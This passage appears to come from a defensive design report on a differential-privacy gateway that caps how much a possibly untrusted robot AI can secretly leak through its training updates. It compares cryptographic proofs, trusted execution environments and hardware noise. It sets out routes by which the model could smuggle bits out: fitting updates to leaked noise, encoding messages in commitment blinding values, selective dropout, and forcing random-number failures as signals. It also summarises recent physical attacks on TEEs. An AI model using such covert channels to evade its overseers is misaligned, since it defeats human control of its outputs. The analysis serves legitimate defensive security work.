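Biswas and Cormode also prove that no such protocol with a fixed number of rounds can be secure against both a prover and a verifier with unlimited computing power. They rely on an earlier theorem, which shows that when two parties with unlimited computing power try to toss a fair public coin, one of them can always make it land on a chosen side with almost 71% probability. If the two could generate a fair secret bit, they could reveal it and have a fair public coin, which the theorem rules out.

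A designer can still choose which side gets the unconditional protection. Pedersen commitments hide their contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but they are binding only while the discrete logarithm problem remains hard. This suits the gateway because a recipient can attack a stored record of the protocol for decades, whereas a dishonest prover has to break the commitment while the protocol runs. The gateway loses this benefit if it computes its secret bits from a short seed, because a future computer might recover the seed.

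### Faster proofs

*VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) replaces the separate coin tosses with seeds. A server that holds private data commits to a secret seed, the verifier replies with a public one, and a generator expands their sum into random bits. Each bit depends on whether a certain number is a perfect square modulo a large prime, and the server can prove this with very little computation. The generator has been studied much less than AES.

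The server turns the bits into discrete Laplace noise, which takes only whole-number values, by generating two random whole numbers and subtracting one from the other. The binary digits of each number are independent, so the server can draw each digit separately by comparing a few random bits with a fixed threshold. Doubling the noise scale therefore adds only a little work, whereas binomial noise would need four times as many coin flips.

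Sun and He report that proving is between 50 and about 4,000,000 times faster than with binomial noise. The gains are greatest at strict privacy settings. The binomial method takes more than half an hour for a single count at ε = 0.001. The largest speed-ups are less certain because Sun and He estimated the slowest binomial times instead of measuring them.

They leave discrete Gaussian noise as an open problem for their system. The usual samplers generate candidates until one passes a test, but the proof system needs a fixed number of steps. The gateway could use Laplace noise instead, but at the same variance the ceiling would be 1.44 bits, twice the Gaussian figure. Laplace noise has a sharper peak, which makes small shifts easier to detect.

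Bell and colleagues proved that noise was sampled from a truncated discrete Gaussian distribution, as part of certifying that a simple image classifier was trained with differential privacy. The full certification took about three hours on a laptop, mostly spent checking gradients, compared with roughly 100 hours for an earlier method. Proving the sampling of one noise value with a standard deviation of 1 took 0.15 milliseconds.

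The gateway doesn't have to prove how the robot trained, so it could skip the gradient checks. At 0.15 milliseconds each, a million noise values would take two and a half minutes. Over a simulated local network, with a different computer, each value took 2.4 milliseconds, or about 40 minutes for a million. Either total would fit into a night, but both are extrapolated from a classifier with 784 parameters, whose certification needed about 12,500 noise values on a grid of 1/256.

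Other work addresses different tasks. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) has each participant prove that it randomised its own answer to a survey question correctly, which takes less than half a second per participant on average. *PAC to the Future* (2026) considers proofs for a framework that automatically finds the smallest sufficient amount of noise, and describes the computing overhead as a challenge. Automatic adjustment would be unsuitable for the gateway if the robot's data could affect the noise scale.

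None of these works reports a proof for an update of a million numbers. The technique looks feasible at that size, but someone would have to build and measure it.

### What the prover knows

In all the protocols above, the prover knows the noise. This is acceptable for a statistical office, which already has the exact data and wants to protect it. It is also acceptable for the gateway if it keeps the noise secret and then erases it. But the proof covers only how the gateway drew the noise, so a dishonest gateway could still send the noise to the recipient.

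The robot must not know the noise before it fixes its update, because it could then pass about 8 million bits a night. A designer might still want the robot to be the prover, for instance to keep the exact update from the gateway. The robot would then have to commit to its update before anyone determines the noise.

Some of the protocols already enforce this order. Bell and colleagues require the prover to commit to the trained model before the noise is drawn. Sun and colleagues require each participant to commit to both its answer and its share of the randomness before the server sends its own share. They prove that a participant who sees the server's share before committing can try different random shares until it likes the result, then submit that result with a valid proof.

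An early commitment prevents the robot from fitting its update to the noise, but it doesn't hide the noise from the recipient. In the coin-tossing protocol, the verifier's bits are public, so only the prover's bits keep the noise secret. The robot, as the prover, could agree on its bits with the recipient in advance. The recipient could then combine them with the public bits to compute the noise and subtract it, and every proof would still be valid.

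The ceiling therefore depends on how the gateway, as verifier, handles its share of the randomness:

| When the robot commits to its update | The gateway's share of the randomness | Ceiling in bits per update |
|---|---|---|
| After learning the noise | Any | About 8 million |
| Before the noise is fixed | Public | About 8 million |
| Before the noise is fixed | A secret 256-bit seed that the robot learns afterwards | About 22,700 on average, if the robot leaks seeds over many nights |
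| Before the noise is fixed | Secret, with fresh random bits for every number | 0.72 |

Even in the last arrangement, the gateway must check the robot's proof and then discard it, because the proof can carry a message too. The robot chooses the blinding values in its commitments, so it can try different values until a commitment ends in the bits it wants. Matching any ten bits takes about a thousand tries on average. A proof with many commitments could carry a much longer message than the update could.

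The gateway must also account for a robot that sees the noisy result and then refuses to send it. Sun and colleagues call this selective dropout, and their protocol doesn't prevent it. If the gateway replaces a withheld result with zeros and fresh noise, the robot's choice can raise the ceiling from 0.72 to at most about 1.75 bits.

Vεrity, a system used for comparison, prevents this kind of choice by hiding the result from the participant. The server sends encrypted randomness, and the participant computes the noisy answer without decrypting anything. One randomised yes-or-no answer took the participant about 24 minutes and the server slightly longer, so a million such answers would take the participant 45 years.

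If the gateway is allowed to read the update, it is much simpler for the gateway to add the noise itself. The proof can then serve its original purpose of showing an auditor that the gateway drew the noise correctly.

### Dividing the trust among several parties

A designer who doesn't want to rely on one source of noise can involve several parties, an idea older than verifiable differential privacy. In *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* (2004), Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa designed polls in which respondents randomise their answers to sensitive questions without being able to cheat in the process. Biswas and Cormode classify the method as secure against participants who break the rules, but less accurate than central differential privacy and impossible for an outsider to audit.

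In *Our Data, Ourselves* (2006), Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues had a group of computers generate the noise jointly, so that no single one had to be trusted. Sun and He point out that such protocols assume a certain portion of the computers, such as half or two-thirds, is honest. Their protocol doesn't need this assumption to check the result, because an outside verifier checks each server's proof, but keeping the data private still requires some of the servers to be honest.

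#### Combining seeds

Suppose the robot's owners, an independent auditor and the gateway each choose a 256-bit seed, and the gateway combines the three with exclusive-or. If even one seed is random and secret, nobody who knows the other two can predict the result. The noise doesn't increase, because the gateway still draws only one noise vector.

All three must commit to their seeds before revealing them. Otherwise, the last one could wait to see the other seeds and then choose its own to make the combination equal a value already agreed with the recipient. The owners and the auditor should also reveal their seeds only to the gateway, over encrypted connections. If the seeds were public, the recipient could compute the noise, and a party that disliked the result could drop out to force a new draw.

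This arrangement protects against a bad source of seeds but not against a bad gateway, because the gateway sees all three seeds and computes the noise. Protection against the recipient still depends on the generator, because a classical joint coin toss cannot create additional randomness (Amer, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025, *Applications of Certified Randomness*).

#### Adding noise vectors

Alternatively, several machines can each add their own noise, as with two independent samplers, and none of them needs to know the total. The honest machines must supply enough noise by themselves, so if up to t of K machines may be dishonest, each must add 1/(K − t) of the required variance. If all of them are honest, the total is K/(K − t) times the required variance.

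*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three servers, each of which adds noise with half the required variance to a combined model update. If one server subtracts its own noise, the other two still provide the full variance. Biswas and Cormode allow all but one of the machines to be dishonest, so every machine has to add noise with the full variance.

| Machines | Dishonest machines tolerated | Total noise variance if all are honest | Ceiling in bits if all are honest |
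|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 0.07 |

In each case, the designer can rely only on the 0.72-bit ceiling, which holds even if the dishonest machines contribute no noise. Yet the extra noise triples the variance, so the robot's owners have to pool three times as many updates to learn a lesson equally well.

The noise vectors must also be independent. Sun and He give the example of two servers that agree to add r and −r. Each value has the correct distribution, so checking the servers separately doesn't reveal the problem, but the two values cancel and add no noise. In Sun and He's protocol, the verifier sends each server a separate random seed after the servers have committed to their own seeds, so the servers can't coordinate their noise by agreeing on seeds beforehand.

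## Where to run the mechanism: gateway, trusted execution environment or separate hardware

A gateway can be anything from a program on the robot's own computer to a server in a locked room. Its location determines which of the six premises hold because of how the machines are built, and which hold only while other software behaves as intended. There are four main options:

- **A separate process on the robot's computer.** The operating system gives the mechanism its own memory and keeps the training program out of it.

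- **A trusted execution environment (TEE) in the same computer.** The processor itself isolates the mechanism, even from the operating system.

- **A separate device on the only outbound link.** A small computer with its own processor and memory sits between the robot and the network.

- **A server in the docking station.** The robot hands over its update by cable while it charges.

| Premise | Separate process | TEE in the robot | Device on the link | Docking server |
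|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every export passes through the mechanism | Only if the operating system blocks every other route | No, other software runs the network hardware | Yes, if the robot has no other link | Yes, if the robot has no radio |
| 2. The clip holds for the released update | While the operating system is secure | While the TEE is secure | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The robot doesn't know the noise in advance | While the operating system is secure and shared hardware leaks nothing | Yes, if the TEE fixes the update before drawing noise | Yes | Yes |
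| 4. The recipient never learns the noise | While the operating system is secure | Until someone attacks the hardware | Yes, if the device erases the noise | Yes, if the server erases the noise |
| 5. Each update gets one draw | No, if the robot can restart or copy the process | Only with a record kept outside the robot | Yes, with its own permanent record | Yes, and it can count for a whole fleet |
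| 6. The sampler is correct | Outsiders cannot check which code ran | Attestation shows which code ran | Depends on checks of the code and the entropy source | Same, with more room for a second sampler |

A separate process is the weakest option. If the AI system maintains the robot's software, it may have administrator rights, which would let it read the noise or change the clip norm. Even without those rights, it shares a processor with the mechanism, and Haeberlen and colleagues considered covert channels practically impossible to eliminate in that case.

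A TEE protects the mechanism's memory but can't force the robot to use the mechanism. The robot's ordinary software still operates the network hardware and can send data that bypasses the TEE. To prevent this, something on the outbound link has to block everything except releases signed by the TEE. But if the designer has to put a trusted device on the link anyway, that device could run the mechanism itself.

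A separate device satisfies the first premise through its wiring, provided the robot has no Bluetooth, service port or removable memory card that bypasses the device. If the robot's battery powers the device, the robot may be able to switch it off and on, so the record of past releases must survive a power cut. Software updates for the device must not come through the robot.

A docking server is easier to guard and inspect, and one server can count exports for many robots. However, a warehouse robot usually receives and confirms its orders by radio. Those confirmations are exports too, so the robot would have to work offline between dockings or send them through another gateway.

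### How a TEE shows what it is running

Intel's SGX isolates a single program in a protected area called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Eichner and colleagues built their system on SEV-SNP.

1. **Isolation.** The robot's ordinary software, called the host, loads the mechanism into memory. The processor encrypts that memory and stops other software from reading it.

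2. **Measurement.** The processor computes a hash of the first code to run, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. That code hashes the next layer before starting it, and so on up to the mechanism.

3. **Key generation.** The mechanism creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.

4. **Attestation.** The processor signs a report that links the hashes to the mechanism's public key. The processor's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.

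5. **Verification.** The owners check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the code that reviewers approved.

6. **Release.** The mechanism clips the update, adds noise and signs the result, so the owners can tell that approved code produced it.

A hash is useful only if reviewers can connect it to readable source code. Eichner and colleagues publish their code with instructions for reproducible builds, and their lowest layer is small enough for one expert to review completely. They also record approved versions in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Outsiders can therefore find every version that a phone would accept without inspecting any phones.

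Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct. A sampler with a planted flaw would still get a valid attestation report if the reviewers had approved it.

The host also keeps considerable control:

- It decides when the TEE runs and can pause it, so it can influence when a release appears.

- It stores the TEE's files. The TEE can encrypt them, but the host can delete them or supply old copies.

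- It can restart the TEE or start several copies, which is why the record of past releases has to be elsewhere.

- It carries every message to and from the TEE, and can delay, repeat or insert messages.

A host that controls the messages can do little harm if it only supplies updates, because the capacity bound already allows for any update the robot might submit. Letting the host control the settings is more dangerous, because it could lower the noise scale without changing the hash of the code. Eichner and colleagues have the TEE sign its privacy settings so that their ledger can check them. A simpler option for the robot's mechanism is to write the clip norm and noise scale into the measured code.

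A separate chip in the robot, with a counter that only goes up, doesn't reliably solve the problem of restarts. Takagi and Hasegawa point out that an enclave can't verify that such a chip is in the same machine. The host could connect the enclave to a chip elsewhere whose counter had not yet recorded tonight's release. Measuring how quickly the chip replies doesn't reliably reveal the switch on a fast local network.

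### Where Google puts the clipping and noise

Eichner and colleagues faced a similar problem with untrusted code, because some users of their system want to process private data with proprietary programs that outsiders can't inspect. The system lets such a program change one person's data in any way and produce a single output. Open-source code then limits the size of that output, combines it with other people's outputs and adds noise. DP holds whatever the proprietary program does, because the clipping and noise come after it. The code for these last steps has few settings, which makes it easier to check.

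The system must clear the proprietary program's memory after it processes each person's data. Otherwise, the program could copy one person's data into the outputs for many others, and the noise would be too weak to hide it. The robot can remember a secret and repeat it in every update, but the capacity bound already allows for this.

*DuetSGX* (Nguyen, Darais and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier example of using a TEE to add noise. This proof of concept automatically checks that each database query satisfies DP, runs it in an SGX enclave and adds noise only to the final results. The robot's mechanism always performs the same operation, so reviewers can check it once in advance.

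Eichner and colleagues do not guarantee protection against attacks that use physical access to the hardware, side channels, or flaws in the processor or the software inside the TEE. A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as the time an operation takes. They stress that their privacy guarantees depend on keeping both noise samples and cryptographic keys secret. On SEV-SNP, the host can observe which areas of memory a program uses. The memory encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An observer can therefore tell whether a value has changed without being able to read it.

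Side channels are a particular concern in the robot because the model may control the host. The mechanism can reduce the risk by copying the whole update into protected memory before it draws any noise. If the noise leaks during the draw, the robot can no longer fit tonight's update to it.

Even with this precaution, the robot can interrupt draws it dislikes, and preventing that requires an outside record. It can also pass a leaked seed to the recipient, and preventing that requires fresh physical randomness for every number.

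### Attacks on TEEs since 2023

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of commercial TEEs. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists several attacks from 2023 and 2024 on Intel and AMD TEEs, including CacheWarp, which it describes as the first software-based attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP. It also notes that in February 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. The weakness could let an attacker load malicious microcode.

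Other attacks tamper with the memory hardware. Researchers disclosed one of these, BadRAM, in late 2024, and SecurityWeek reports that it uses $10 equipment to break the protections of AMD's TEE. In autumn 2025, researchers published three more that place a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Disclosed | Affected products |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory |
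| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory |

Intel explains that WireTap only observes encrypted memory traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with memory addresses to read and change protected data. Both can reveal the keys that SGX uses for attestation.

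*TEE.fail* is the most relevant attack for a new design because it affects current server processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had all available security updates. With those keys, they could sign reports for programs that were not running in a TEE. They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors while running the workload without protection. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the host didn't stop someone who could physically observe the memory traffic.

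Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple tools. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks partly because they "require a very high degree of sophistication", and that reason is now much weaker.

Intel said in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its view that such physical attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no mitigation and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't replace the memory encryption in existing processors. They trace the problem to the decision to use weaker encryption in the server versions of SGX, which support up to a terabyte of protected memory. Earlier versions used stronger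 encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes.

The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the manufacturers' argument. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), on his blog Schneier on Security, he writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The disagreement is partly about what customers expect. Chuang and colleagues note that server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, yet many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

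### A robot outside the data centre

An attacker would have to get past a data centre's locks, guards and entry records, though these measures are not perfect. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, warns that maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

A warehouse robot carries its TEE around with it, so the TEE is much easier to reach than one in a data centre, where operators can keep strangers away. Night staff, repair firms, thieves and anyone who buys the robot used could all have time alone with it, and any of them might be the recipient or work for the recipient. A robot with an arm might even be able to open its own case or another robot's.

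A physical attack on the robot's TEE could expose the noise or the attestation key. An attacker who reads the noise while the mechanism is running can remove it from that night's release. Extracting the key would do more lasting damage, because the attacker could then run a mechanism without noise and sign reports that it was the approved one, even from another machine after the robot was back at work.

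Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check that a TEE is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only individual processors they know are in safe locations. A list of the fleet's processors would block a key taken from an unrelated machine, but not one extracted from one of the fleet's own robots.

A separate device on the robot is also vulnerable, because someone with a screwdriver could replace it or run a cable around it, and the first premise would then fail. A locked compartment, seals and regular inspection reduce this risk. Erasing the noise after each release prevents a stolen device from exposing old updates. A docking server, by contrast, can stay in a locked room.

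The robot may not have a suitable TEE. Eichner and colleagues used TEEs only on servers because they are not widely available on phones, and the robot's processor may likewise support neither SEV-SNP nor TDX.

### Random bits from the processor

Wherever the mechanism runs, it needs a physical source of unpredictable bits. An ordinary Linux computer collects some of them from the timing of its disks and other hardware. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), these timings come through the host, which the model may control. The mechanism therefore has to rely largely on the processor's built-in random number generator.

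In Intel's version, as Garfinkel and Leclerc describe it, a noisy circuit produces a rapid stream of bits, and a conditioner based on the AES cipher condenses them into more uniform values. Programs get the results through two processor instructions. RDSEED returns conditioned physical randomness, for use as seeds. RDRAND uses the conditioned values to seed a second generator, which can produce up to 65,408 bits from one seed. A gateway that needs fresh physical randomness for all its noise should therefore use RDSEED. However, using RDSEED alone has its own risk, because in a 2015 analysis that Garfinkel and Leclerc cite, cryptographers could prove stronger security for RDRAND and called the result for RDSEED "potentially worrisome".

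RDRAND and RDSEED can both fail if programs request bits faster than the hardware can supply them. Intel recommends up to 10 attempts for RDRAND and 100 for RDSEED, but Garfinkel and Leclerc note that it isn't clear what a program should do after that. If every attempt fails, the gateway should stop without releasing anything. All the processor's cores share the generator, so a robot running on the same processor might be able to cause such failures by making many requests, and use the missing releases as signals. A separate device with its own generator avoids this.

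#### Starting without enough entropy

A computer that has just started may have little unpredictable information from which to generate random numbers. Garfinkel and Leclerc explain that data-centre machines have no mouse or keyboard, and that their serial numbers, clocks and early hardware signals are predictable. Solid-state drives also lack the irregular delays of spinning disks. A small gateway that starts at the same time every night has this problem too.

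An assessment of Linux's random number generator found that it had collected enough entropy by the time the standard request for random bytes succeeded. This was true of both physical and virtual machines, but only if they had a high-resolution timer. Machines without one would have little entropy after starting, which matters when choosing a cheap processor for the gateway. The gateway's software must also wait for the generator to be ready instead of using a weaker source.

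#### AMD's RDSEED fault

In October 2025, AMD disclosed a fault in processors based on its Zen 5 design. The 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the RDSEED instruction could return zero too often while reporting success. The 64-bit form worked correctly. The fault was first reported on a public mailing list for Linux developers. AMD rated it as high severity and warned that a local attacker might be able to influence the values the instruction returned.

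Suppose the gateway built a 256-bit seed from eight 32-bit values. If seven of them were wrongly zero, only about 34 billion seeds would be possible. A recipient testing a trillion seeds a second could try them all in about 0.03 seconds. The noise would still look Gaussian, and a program that checked for reported failures would find none.

AMD's temporary remedies were to use the 64-bit form of RDSEED, hide the instruction from software, or treat every zero as a failure. The last option rarely rejects a valid result, since a working 16-bit generator returns zero only once in 65,536 requests on average. Hiding the instruction is safe only if the software has another good source of randomness. It would make things worse if the mechanism switched to the clock without warning when it couldn't find RDSEED.

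AMD scheduled most of its fixes for October to December 2025. The affected products include embedded processors, which manufacturers build into machines, and the fix for one embedded series was due on 26 December, about two months after the disclosure. A gateway therefore needs a way to receive such fixes without letting the robot handle them.

#### Health tests and altered generators

Hardware random number generators usually test themselves. NIST's SP 800-90 series of standards covers algorithms that stretch a seed (Part A), physical entropy sources (Part B) and ways to combine the two (Part C). Part B describes health tests that run continuously. One detects a value that repeats too many times in a row, and another a value that appears too often within a set number of samples. Intel's generator also runs tests at startup and during use, and shuts down if its output fails them.

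These tests can detect when a physical source has stopped working or become badly biased. They may not detect an error in how the processor passes the result to a program, as in AMD's case, so the gateway should also check the values it receives.

An altered generator is harder to detect. Suppose someone changed a chip so that each seed had only 32 unpredictable bits and the rest were fixed and secret. AES would turn each seed into output that passed every practical statistical test, but anyone who knew the fixed bits could try all the seeds in a few milliseconds. Testing the noisy circuit before the conditioner might reveal the change, but RDSEED and RDRAND give software only processed values. Combining the processor's output with an independent source, as the Census Bureau planned to do, protects the gateway as long as either source is unpredictable.

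### Hardware that adds the noise

*DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the clipping and noise into an accelerator, the chip that performs most of the arithmetic in training. Its threat model is close to the robot's because it assumes that the training program may be malicious.

The training program can perform any computation. To export a result, it must use special instructions that send the gradients through a unit that clips them and adds noise. The chip marks the unit's output as safe and tracks that mark in memory. A privileged program, which the training program doesn't control, allows only marked data to leave the device. The hardware also enforces a privacy budget.

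Training slowed by less than 0.3% in simulations of four accelerators. A circuit design needed about 0.01% more chip area and 0.07% more power. Sanjaya and colleagues have not reported a manufactured chip. They assume that the device's system software is trustworthy and that the attacker has no physical access. For the robot, the privileged program would therefore have to be outside the model's control.

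DataGuard can clip either the whole batch of training examples or each example separately. Both methods can give valid privacy guarantees, but only whole-batch clipping is suitable for the robot, because clipping each example doesn't limit the combined vector to the clip norm. If the noise multiplier, which scales the noise relative to the clip norm, is 1, whole-batch clipping gives a noise scale of twice the clip norm, so one training step can carry at most 0.18 bits.

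#### Noise in the sensors

Another approach is to add noise to the data before the training program receives it. *SoK* (2021), a survey of hardware and software security, notes that this suits small sensors with little computing power, but warns that correlated behaviour in the hardware could break the guarantee. Sanjaya and colleagues report that noisy input lowers a model's accuracy much more than noisy gradients do, and that nobody has applied the approach to text, images or video.

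*E-MagDiP* (Kalupahana, Ranjan and Peh, 2026) tested using separate hardware to add noise to headsets that measure brain activity. Many commercial headsets don't allow changes to their software, so a nearby radio transmitted a Gaussian signal that disturbed the measurements. The experiments used three unmodified headsets, and ten people took part in the user trials. A classifier was 1.2% more accurate with this noise than with an existing software method.

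The privacy guarantee was very weak, with ε = 38.12 for a group of 100 people. At that setting, one person's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 36 million billion.

Kalupahana and colleagues also considered using the headsets' natural noise. For 100 people and ε = 32, one research headset needed noise with a standard deviation of 34.33 microvolts. Its natural noise was 38.4 microvolts with its interference filter off but only 5.7 with the filter on, so most of the noise came from the surroundings. The researchers judged it too unreliable to guarantee privacy. The two consumer headsets had at most 3.46 microvolts of natural noise, while a single-channel headset could need 21.71.

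Sensor noise can protect the people a robot records, because later processing can't restore details that the robot never received. But a robot with noisy sensors can still write an exact message into its update, so the gateway has to add noise after the robot has finished computing.

#### Noise in a radio link

Natural noise can also enter after the robot sends its update. In over-the-air federated learning, many devices simultaneously transmit their updates as analogue radio signals, which add together on the way to the receiver. The signal's power replaces the squared clip norm, and the receiver's electrical noise replaces the gateway's noise. Neither the robot nor the recipient can calculate that electrical noise from a seed.

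But the amount of noise relative to the signal depends on the receiver. In open space, a receiver at half the distance picks up four times the power, which would raise the ceiling from 0.72 to 2.9 bits. At a tenth of the distance, the ceiling would be 72 bits. A better antenna has a similar effect, and several receivers could combine their signals to average out the noise. The designer would also need a transmitter whose maximum power the robot couldn't change. Radio noise could add to the gateway's noise, but the designer shouldn't count on it for the ceiling.

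### Combining placements

A TEE is more useful in the docking station than in the robot. The locked room provides the physical security that TEE manufacturers assume, and every export passes through the station because the robot's only cable runs there. The TEE protects the noise from the server's other software and gives the owners evidence of which code ran. If someone breaks the TEE, the robot still can't read or change the mechanism, because it runs on a separate server.

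Eichner and colleagues decided against specialised hardware because it is harder for outsiders to verify, harder to supply in large numbers and slower. These are good reasons for a service that processes data from many phones, but weaker ones for a gateway that performs one simple operation a night. Outsiders would still need published code and an inspection of the device to verify the gateway.

Several machines can also each add part of the noise. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues, 2020) uses TEEs as an extra layer of security and divides the required noise variance equally among them. If an attacker breaks one of ten TEEs and removes its noise, 90% of the variance remains. In the robot's case, the ceiling would rise to only 0.80 bits, provided every update was still clipped.

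Two complete gateways in series would not work. The first would release a noisy vector of length about 1,000, and the second would clip it to length 1, shrinking the lesson to about a thousandth of its size. If the second only added noise, it couldn't make up for a missing clip in the first.

Three machines in a row could protect against either failure. The first would clip the update, the second would clip it again and add noise, and the third would add more noise. With all three working, the ceiling would be 0.36 bits. If any one of them passed its input through unchanged, the other two would still clip the update and add enough noise to keep the ceiling at 0.72 bits. This would not protect against a hostile second machine, which could amplify the clipped update until the third machine's noise no longer hid it.
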